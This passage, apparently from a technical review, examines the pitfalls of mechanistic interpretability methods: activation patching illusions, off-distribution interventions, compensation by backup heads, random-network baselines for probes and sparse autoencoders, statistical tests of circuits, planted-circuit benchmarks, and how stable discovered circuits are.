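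In the IOI circuit, the name mover heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object on normal sentences. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the two names swapped roles and the heads kept working normally. When they added noise to that word instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to one and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the normal values of the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 49% of the lost logit difference, compared with 104% after word replacement. Someone who used only noise might conclude that the S-inhibition heads can recover only about half of the lost logit difference, when they can recover all of it.

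Zhang and Nanda also found that the choice of output measure can make a test miss a part. Head 11.10 is one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, so restoring it in a corrupted run should make the indirect object less likely. But after word replacement, the probability of the indirect object averaged only 0.03, so it could hardly fall further. The head's effect was −0.022, which did not reach their cut-off of about −0.027 for detecting a negative effect. They did detect the head when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

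Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks in five language models and ablated each task's circuit while the model did the other tasks. For most tasks, ablating a circuit made of heads and whole MLP layers did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for circuits found with EAP-IG and 5.4 points for those found with another method. Circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani mainly used zero ablation, but their conclusions also held with mean ablation. As with the capital neurons, the comparison with random parts showed that the chosen parts mattered, but not that they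 had the function they were named for.

### How patching can create a pathway

Patching in values from a real prompt avoids many of these problems, but it can cause another when researchers patch only one direction in a layer's activation space. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how with a very small network. The network takes a number x and computes three hidden values: h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x.

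The information travels through h₃. The value h₁ also tracks the input, but it is "disconnected" because the output does not depend on it. The value h₂ is "dormant" because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches activations from a run on an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
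| Input 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, patching the diagonal gives the sum h₁ + h₂ its value from the other run and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ unchanged. The sum must rise from 1 to 5 while the difference stays at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The variation in h₁ between the runs has therefore changed h₂, which changes the output. The researcher sees exactly the output expected if the diagonal carried x, even though h₂ never changes when the network runs normally.

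Real MLP layers provide many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the output. Some directions within those dimensions will still track information that the layer receives.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the signal that determines whether the name mover heads avoid the first or the second name. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this signal in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The MLP lies between the heads that send the signal and the heads that receive it, and the original IOI study had found that it contributes little. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. A drop of more than 100% in the logit difference means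 the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patch | Drop in logit difference | Sentences where the answer flips |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

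For the residual stream direction, the "disconnected part" is the part that the three name mover heads cannot read. Removing it made little difference to the direction's effect, whereas removing the MLP direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues considered another interpretation, that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out. They thought this unlikely, partly because they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and that direction can't depend on anything the MLP learned.

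### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions are facts about the network's geometry that a good method should discover.

Their main argument is about the check in which researchers remove a direction's disconnected part and patch what is left. They applied it to h₃, which everyone agrees carries the information in the small network. Part of that direction is also disconnected, since raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ appears to be an illusion too. If the remaining vector is rescaled to length one, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the patch gives 5 again, but so does the same patch for the misleading diagonal. With or without rescaling, the check fails to single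 out the diagonal in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the coordinates makes the diagonal the genuine carrier and the other two directions a disconnected and dormant pair. They think it is less artificial in a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% in the table as a failure to find anything. They point out that a drop of about 50% in the logit difference can be trivial, as when the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so one that moves the logit difference halfway is important even if it rarely flips the answer on its own. This is a reasonable defence for the IOI task, where the average logit difference is about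 3.5 and the two names rarely have such similar probabilities.

A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is more open to criticism. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and probably would not work for any other facts.

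The two groups agree about where the name-order signal is. Wu and colleagues' own search flipped about 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream after layer 8, and about 4% when applied to that layer's MLP. They still disagree about what to call the MLP direction. The result with random weights seems the best reason not to name the direction after the signal, since that result does not rely on the disputed check.

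### Activations the network never produces

The patch along the diagonal worked by setting h₂ to 2, a value it never has on any input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions often push activations outside their normal range like this. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. A patch that takes the first neuron's value from one input and the second's from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though each value is normal on its own. They prove that such combinations must exist unless the range of activations is a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes. They also found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and a version of distributed alignment search,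 produce activations outside the normal range.

These departures can be harmless, for example when the change doesn't affect any later part of the network. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how they can also be misleading. It adds up the activations of three units and classifies an input as A if the sum is above zero. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the difference between the average A and B activations in the previous layer.

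| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first B input now counts as A only because the intervention activates unit 3, which is inactive on every normal input. If we looked only at the classifications, the intervention would seem to have found what distinguishes the classes, because both B inputs now count as A. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation to the nearest mixture of normal A activations, unit 3 switched off and the score no longer crossed the boundary. They also describe changes that have no visible effect in the contexts tested but alter the answer in others.

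Grant and colleagues partly remedy this by training the alignment map with a penalty for moving activations away from normal ones that have the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced these departures without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On artificial data, maps that caused smaller departures also tended to work better on classes outside their training set. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but do not rule them out.

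The capital neurons are a simple example of the same problem. Setting one to zero typically changed its activation about 20 times as much as changing the question did.

### When the network makes up for the damage

An intervention can also make an important component look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because eight backup heads took over much of the copying. McGrath and colleagues later described similar compensation between whole layers and called it the Hydra effect. Makelov and colleagues cite this effect as one way patching can miss an important component.

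Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the logit difference, and later heads add an extra 2.8 when it is missing. Ablating the head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. This correctly measures how much worse the model gets without the head, but it understates how much the head contributes when the model is intact. To measure that contribution, a researcher has to stop the later heads from responding, either by path patching from the head straight to the logits or by ablating the later heads as well.

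A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a part is idle, because other parts may take over its role. It is not evidence that the part is important either. If researchers could explain every failed ablation by assuming unseen backups, no ablation result would count against a named mechanism. They need separate evidence for the part's role, such as the copying test on the name movers, and should be able to find the parts that take over.

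### Four conditions for an admissible intervention

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state exactly what quantity they are estimating and which class of interventions their claim covers. For example, if changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse requests, this shows that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism. A mechanism term makes a further claim about a part's job, so some interventions test it better than others. The following four conditions are a synthesis of the cases above, and no single paper proposes them as a set. An intervention is a fair test of a mechanism term if:

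- it changes only what the claim is about;
- it keeps activations within a range the network normally visits, or the researcher can justify leaving that range;
- it varies the content named in the role description;
- the researcher chooses it before seeing its result.

How much of the network an intervention may change depends on the claim being tested. The claim that the name mover heads write the name directly into the output is about one route, so a test is unfair if it lets the backup heads respond. The backup heads should be free to respond when testing the claim that the model needs these three heads, because that claim is about the whole network, and the 5% drop counts against it. Adding noise to the second "John" is an unfair test of a claim about the S-inhibition heads, because the noise also disrupts how the name movers divide their attention in ways that restoring the S-inhibition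 heads does not repair.

The second condition excludes the patch along the diagonal and the change that switched on unit 3. Researchers can look for similar problems by recording which later units are active on normal inputs and checking whether an intervention activates others. But they sometimes have good reasons to push activations outside their normal range. A steady signal hardly varies, so substituting its value from a similar prompt can't show whether the network depends on it. Zero ablation is therefore a reasonable test of a name like "the steady-signal neurons". Backup heads also act mostly when another component is missing, so researchers have to damage the network to see what they do.

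Zero ablation fails the third condition for "the capital neurons" because it removes the neurons' whole contribution instead of exchanging one city's information for another's. Resampling from other capital questions meets it. A negative result is more convincing if the same exchange works somewhere else in the network. In the IOI experiments, patching the whole residual stream between sentences with different name orders reversed the model's average preference, so badly chosen sentences can't explain why the same patch failed in the MLP. Ablating another task's circuit, as Li and Subramani did, tests whether the effect is specific to the task, but it doesn't vary the content that any single part is supposed to carry.

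The last condition matters because researchers can choose among many procedures. Scores for the same IOI circuit range from below zero to above 100%, so someone who tried several procedures could report whichever supported the name. Methods that search for the best direction make this choice automatically, so researchers should test the result on prompts not used in the search. Makelov and colleagues did this for the IOI task, using new names and sentence templates, but not for the pairs of facts.

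Yavuz wrote down definitions and decision rules before each step and listed the later changes. The original threshold for an effective subset was half the normal margin. None of the 4,096 subsets reached it, so Yavuz replaced it with thresholds relative to the full group's effect. Yavuz also corrected the first version of mean ablation, which had included the question under test in the average. The test that gave the strongest evidence against "the capital neurons", resampling from other questions, was added after the first pilot. Adding it late does not make the test unfair, because researchers often see the need for a control only after an early result, but the test is worth repeating with the neurons, the replacement questions and the output measure all fixed in advance.

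## Can the same evidence appear where there is no mechanism?

Even a fair intervention chosen in advance can mislead researchers if a network that had learned nothing would have given the same result. Neuroscientists demonstrated a similar problem by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. A scan takes noisy measurements of thousands of small regions, so a few will appear to match any set of pictures by chance unless the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons.

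Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

### Probes on random networks

Méloux and colleagues trained probes on each layer of BERT to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. They then repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with new random weights, and calculated how surprising the trained network's score would be if it were just another random copy:

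p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

B is the number of random copies, and k is the number of those copies that score at least as well as the trained network. If 3 of 100 copies score that well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes on random copies. Even in a random network, the word "awful" has its own vector wherever it appears, and random layers don't erase all the differences between words, so a probe can learn which vectors tend to come from bad reviews.

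Some findings passed the same control. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies, though by a much smaller margin than over a baseline that always chooses the most common label. Another test used probes on Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the model's word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing those vectors through layers with random weights lowered this to about 38%, while the last trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. So the trained layers add something, but much of the apparent "world model" is already in the word vectors.

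### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders in a similar way. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, giving each model either its trained weights or one of several kinds of random weights. One kind kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything else, and another randomised the word vectors too. As a further control, they took a trained model and replaced each word's vector with a new random one every time the word appeared.

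A language model described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked words in new passages activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random models as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. Only the control with inconsistent word vectors scored near chance.

A short calculation shows how a random network can have interpretable features. Suppose a word's vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of concept values that are mostly zeros and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z. The list z is unchanged, and WD is a new set of directions, which an autoencoder can find as it could the original ones. Real layers are also non-linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random non-linear layers can preserve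 or even strengthen this structure.

In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, most features continued to respond to one word or a few. The scores didn't capture this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They also cite two earlier studies in which autoencoders did clearly better on trained models, one on one-layer transformers and the other on models of chess games.

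Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They froze the features' output directions at their random starting values in one version and the input directions in another. In a third, the output directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of whether researchers could use the features to edit one fact without changing others, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

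The third version's features are less random than they may seem, because training could move them a long way towards something useful. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Even so, the result is a problem for treating a high score as evidence that the autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

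A test with known concepts supports this. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions appearing much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

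Random features can also help show that a finding is real. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning, using graphs built from autoencoder features. The effect of fine-tuning was just as clear when one set of random directions replaced the trained autoencoder. The effect is therefore a property of the models, and it does not support the names given to the autoencoder's features.

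### What a random network can rule out

If random weights give the same score as trained ones, the score is not evidence that training produced a mechanism. It isn't evidence against a mechanism either, because a trained network may use information that random layers would also preserve. For example, BERT could use the vector for "awful" to judge a review. To find out, researchers would have to alter that information and see whether the judgement changes.

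Interventions also need controls. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible alignment map could make untrained language models pass every interchange intervention for indirect object identification (IOI), and Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction in an MLP with random weights. In both cases, a search procedure constructed the effect. Simply ablating listed heads is much less likely to produce an effect this way.

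Random circuits in the same trained network are often a better control for a circuit than a network with random weights. GPT-2 small with random weights has no systematic preference for "Mary" over "John", so there is no behaviour for a circuit to preserve, and the faithfulness formula would divide by a number close to zero. Goodfire used a similar control when it compared the Lion King neurons with random neurons.

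Even a good random control tests only one alternative explanation. The "capital neurons" easily outperformed random neurons, but that comparison could not show whether they merely supplied a steady signal.

### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure error. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error:

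L(e) = E[D(q(network), S(q))]

Here q is a question drawn at random from the stated range, q(network) is the network's answer, S(q) is the answer that e predicts, and D measures the difference between the two answers. For a circuit, the question might be what the network outputs on an IOI sentence, and the prediction would be the circuit's output when everything outside it is ablated. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e) if D is 0 when the outputs agree and 1 when they don't.

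Researchers can test only some of the possible inputs, so they should report how uncertain their accuracy estimates are. If a network agrees with an algorithm on 93 of 100 randomly chosen pairs of inputs, the estimated accuracy is 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.86 to 0.97. Researchers usually report only the estimate. Méloux and colleagues also want them to report the best explanation's remaining error, how that explanation compares with stated alternatives, and whether other explanations do equally well.

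One objection is that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the proposed improvements, such as random baselines, are already statistical remedies. Researchers could also choose the questions or the candidates to favour their preferred explanation. The proposal requires them to disclose these choices but doesn't prevent the bias. It also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. In many cases the extra computation is modest, since some controls need only one more pass through the network, and 20 random copies are enough for p to fall just below 0.05.

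But an interval only covers uncertainty within the chosen set-up. If an experiment uses the wrong replacement values, running it on more prompts will estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already developed statistical tests for circuits. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

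- **Equivalence:** the circuit should perform as well as the full network. On a random prompt, each should be about equally likely to get the higher score, so the circuit passes unless there is significant evidence that it wins less than 40% or more than 60% of the time.
- **Independence:** without the circuit, the rest of the network should have no information about the task. Across prompts, its scores should be statistically unrelated to those of the full network.
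- **Minimality:** every edge should matter. Researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added edges and record the change in score. They repeat this many times, then check whether removing any of the circuit's own edges has too small an effect to stand out from these changes.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, two (induction and docstring) from small trained transformers, and two from GPT-2 small. The docstring task is to predict the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

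| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of "x" (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year ("The war lasted from…") | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These standards are demanding, and the equivalence test can be misleading because it doesn't account for the size of the differences. It would fail a circuit that scored 3.55 on every prompt where the network scored 3.56, but pass one that scored 3 points too high on half the prompts and 3 points too low on the rest. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the test found no significant problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one.

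The minimality failures are easier to interpret. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, could be removed without making the circuit less faithful. At least by this measure, both circuits include edges they don't need.

The circuits did much better against random ones. The IOI and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of their networks. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. All but the docstring circuit also passed this test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network.

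The damage was not always a sensible measure, though. When the removed parts were given values from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI circuit changed the scores more than removing the entire network did. This did not happen with zero ablation.

Later work has made random controls more common but has also shown their limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends comparing a circuit with random sets of parts of the same size when testing both necessity and sufficiency, then checking the circuit's effect on other behaviours. The checklist for circuit claims in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a comparison with a baseline. Checking other behaviours would catch circuits like some that Li and Subramani found, which outperformed random sets of parts but were hardly specific to their tasks.

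### Networks with a planted circuit

Random controls show whether a result could arise without the proposed mechanism. To test whether a method can recover a mechanism that does exist, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know.

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns readable code into transformer weights. Researchers know which parts of the transformer carry out each step because the compiler put them there. But these compiled transformers are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition.

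Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic networks by training them to contain a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of a known algorithm to particular parts of a new network, and trained the network to do three things at once:

- It must give the right answers.
- When researchers swap the activations of an assigned part between two inputs, the output must change as the algorithm predicts.
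- When they swap the activations of any other part, the output must stay the same.

Without the last requirement, unassigned parts also learned to affect the answer. Of the 86 networks in the collection, 85 use algorithms from compiled transformers and one uses a simplified IOI circuit.

Even when a circuit has been planted in a model, which circuit counts as correct depends partly on the intervention. The training allows unassigned parts to contribute a constant, since swapping their activations between inputs then changes nothing. When Gupta and colleagues used mean ablation, only the assigned parts mattered, but zero ablation also showed effects from other parts. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, though the result also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

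They tested five discovery methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. Simpler gradient estimates did poorly, possibly because training the networks to meet the requirements perfectly had left them with very small gradients, so this weakness might not appear in ordinary networks.

### Does success carry over to ordinary networks?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared discovery methods on a benchmark of the same name, which has four tasks, four ordinary language models and a network trained to contain a known IOI circuit. For the known circuit, the benchmark scores each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

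Nobody knows the full correct circuit for GPT-2 small, so the benchmark measures faithfulness there. Each method proposes circuits of different sizes, and the score is the average distance of their faithfulness from 1, so 0 is best. The table gives some of the results for the IOI task.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores for edges | 0.44 | 0.75 |
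| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Gradient estimate, corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Most of the gradient methods beat random scores by a wide margin on both networks, so an arbitrary set of edges would not produce their results on GPT-2 small. But the best method on GPT-2 small did worse than chance on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing edges one at a time can miss how they work together. The gradient estimate with average values recovered the planted circuit well but found much less faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, where the benchmark measured faithfulness using values from corrupted prompts.

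The two columns differ in both the network and the measure, so it's unclear which causes the disagreement. A circuit can be faithful without consisting of the planted edges. Measuring faithfulness on the planted network too would help separate the two explanations.

The benchmark also tests methods for finding a particular quantity inside a model, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice science question. In Gemma 2 2B, distributed alignment search found this quantity with an average accuracy of 76% across layers. Selecting individual coordinates of the residual stream gave 63%, and selecting sparse autoencoder features gave 54%. This fits the results of Korznikov and colleagues, since features with good descriptions were not especially good at isolating what the model used.

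Gupta and colleagues warn that methods that succeed on their networks may not succeed on larger ones. Their networks are very small, and each carries out only one algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same parts for many tasks. They still think a method that fails on these simple networks won't work on large models. The result for patching every edge makes that less certain, unless that method's excellent score on GPT-2 small is misleading.

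In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on eight ways of finding circuits, submitted by three teams. Several improved on the earlier scores for the ordinary models. For example, combining four methods lowered the error on multiple-choice questions in Qwen 2.5 0.5B from 0.05 to 0.04. But the paper gives no planted-circuit scores for the new methods, so it isn't known whether they are also better at finding the right edges.

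## Does the search find the same circuit again when the data change?

Researchers haven't built a known circuit into an ordinary language model, so they have no correct answer to check a search against. They can, however, repeat the search on different prompts for the same task. If a name like "the IOI circuit" refers to a particular set of parts, the search should find roughly the same set each time. A repeatable result can still be wrong, because a biased method will repeat its mistakes. But if the set changes with every batch of prompts, the name describes the result of one search, and we learn little about the network from it.

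### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually compare two circuits, A and B, with the Jaccard index. It divides the number of edges that are in both circuits by the number that are in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 80. Together they contain 120 different edges, so the index is 80/120, or about 0.67, even though each circuit shares 80% of its edges with the other. The index also falls when the circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 50 edges lies entirely inside one of 100, the index is 0.5.

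Some overlap will occur by chance. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so two random sets of 100 would share about 0.3 edges on average and score about 0.002. In general, two random sets that each contain a fraction p of the edges will score about p / (2 − p). This is 0.05 when each set contains 10% of the edges and 0.67, the score in the example above, when each contains 80%. A score of 0.67 is therefore strong evidence of agreement between small circuits, but not between circuits that each contain 80% of the network.

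The chance level also depends on which parts a search tends to pick. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 26 MLP layers. If a search picked 22 of them for nearly every task, two random sets of 22 would share about 19 layers and score about 0.73.

### Resampling the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, who also worked on the dead salmon paper, measured how much circuits change when the data change. They used EAP-IG, the gradient-based search, on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and an instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), subject-verb agreement and completing a date with a later year.

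Their main test was the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one and allowing repeats, so some prompts appeared several times in a dataset and others not at all. They then reran the whole search on each and compared every pair of circuits. A second test used newly generated datasets of the same kind, and a third used paraphrased prompts. They also measured circuit error, the proportion of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's.

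They did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, which are very simple. The last two columns therefore average their results for only the other two tasks, so that all three rows cover the same cases.

| Change to the data | Circuit error | Overlap | Error, two shared tasks | Overlap, two shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.440 | 0.561 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
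| Paraphrased prompts | 0.150 | 0.799 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Paraphrasing changed the circuits least, whichever columns we use. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), however, cites a 2025 version of the study as showing that circuits change markedly even under paraphrase. When two circuits of equal size have an overlap of 0.80, about one edge in nine in each is missing from the other, but resampling the original prompts changed the circuits far more.

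That result is odd because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar. But for Llama 3.2 1B on the IOI task, the average circuit error was 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. Repeating some prompts and dropping others should not make circuits that much worse, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts. Méloux and colleagues instead suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the kind of prompt.

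The error also varied widely around its average. Under the bootstrap, it ranged from 0.08 for GPT-2 small to 0.80 for Llama 3.2 1B, both on subject-verb agreement. A circuit that disagrees with its network on 80% of prompts is a poor candidate for a name, even if the search finds it every time. We can infer little from the instability of such circuits about whether faithful ones are stable.

GPT-2 small on the IOI task is a fairer test. The circuits had an average error of 0.11 and an average overlap of 0.67. The search typically returned about 20 edges for this task, so an overlap of 0.67 means that two circuits shared about 16. That is far above chance, but if a researcher had listed the edges of "the IOI circuit" after one run, about four of the 20 would probably have been missing from the next run's circuit. GPT-2 small's overlap on subject-verb agreement was 1.00, but only because the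 search returned the same single edge every time.

### Why the edges change

An edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small by patching every edge separately on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its average effect. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the simplest gradient estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

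Searches average these scores over many prompts, which removes much of the noise. If the standard deviation of an edge's score is half its mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves the mean uncertain by about 5%. With EAP the uncertainty would be 10% or more. Errors of that size can easily move an edge across the cut-off if its score is close to it, but they will rarely remove an edge that scores several times higher. We should therefore expect searches on different data to keep finding the high-scoring edges but to differ on those near the cut-off, at least if some edges matter much more than others.

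The results for the later-year task in GPT-2 small fit this pattern. The researchers varied the data and the search settings together and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any circuit, and a handful appeared in more than 80% of them. The most common edge, from the layer 10 MLP to the logits, appeared in 92%. The Jaccard index gives this edge the same weight as one that appears in a single circuit, and the researchers acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

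Changing the search settings changed the circuit a great deal, even when the data stayed the same. Seven versions of the search on the instruction-trained Llama model used different gradient estimates, replacement values and ways of combining scores across prompts. On the later-year task, six of the seven circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but one had 10 edges, another had 28, and they shared only three, for an index of 0.086. On the IOI task, the lowest index was 0.071, from two circuits that shared a single edge, though all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The circuits in GPT-2 small also changed with the strength of the noise used to corrupt the prompts.

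Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the circuits they tested this way, only the one for subject-verb agreement passes, and it is a single edge. A fixed threshold favours very small circuits like this one, and very large ones, which overlap heavily by chance. Researchers who use it should also report the circuit's size and the overlap expected by chance.

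### Circuits that do come back

Some searches give much more repeatable results. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a circuit that distinguishes people from inanimate causes. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should favour words like "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", words like "storm". They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using three different samples of 500 sentence pairs. The circuits from different samples overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. Each circuit contained about 2% to 13% of its model's edges, so random sets of edges of the same size would overlap by at most about 0.07.

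This is good evidence that the search can find a stable set of edges, but the three samples were very similar. Every sentence followed the template "The [noun] was [verb] by the", and the researchers kept only pairs on which the model made the right distinction by a clear margin. When they replaced the possible answers with names of people, places and products, and removed the final "the", the overlap with the original circuit fell to between 0.39 and 0.68 for circuits of the same size.

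The original circuits still recovered 53% to 91% of the models' behaviour on the new version, so the two tasks probably share part of a mechanism. The index can also be low because one circuit is much larger than the other. For Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest sufficient circuit for the new answers had 1,358 edges, and 1,272 of them were in the original circuit. But the original had 16,806 edges, so the index was only 0.075.

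A circuit's effect can also stay stable when its list of edges changes. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features and used them to steer a model, for example towards less toxic text. They linked two features in different layers if both were active on the same prompts and pointed in similar directions. They then averaged the directions of the linked features in each layer and added a multiple of that average to the residual stream as the model generated text.

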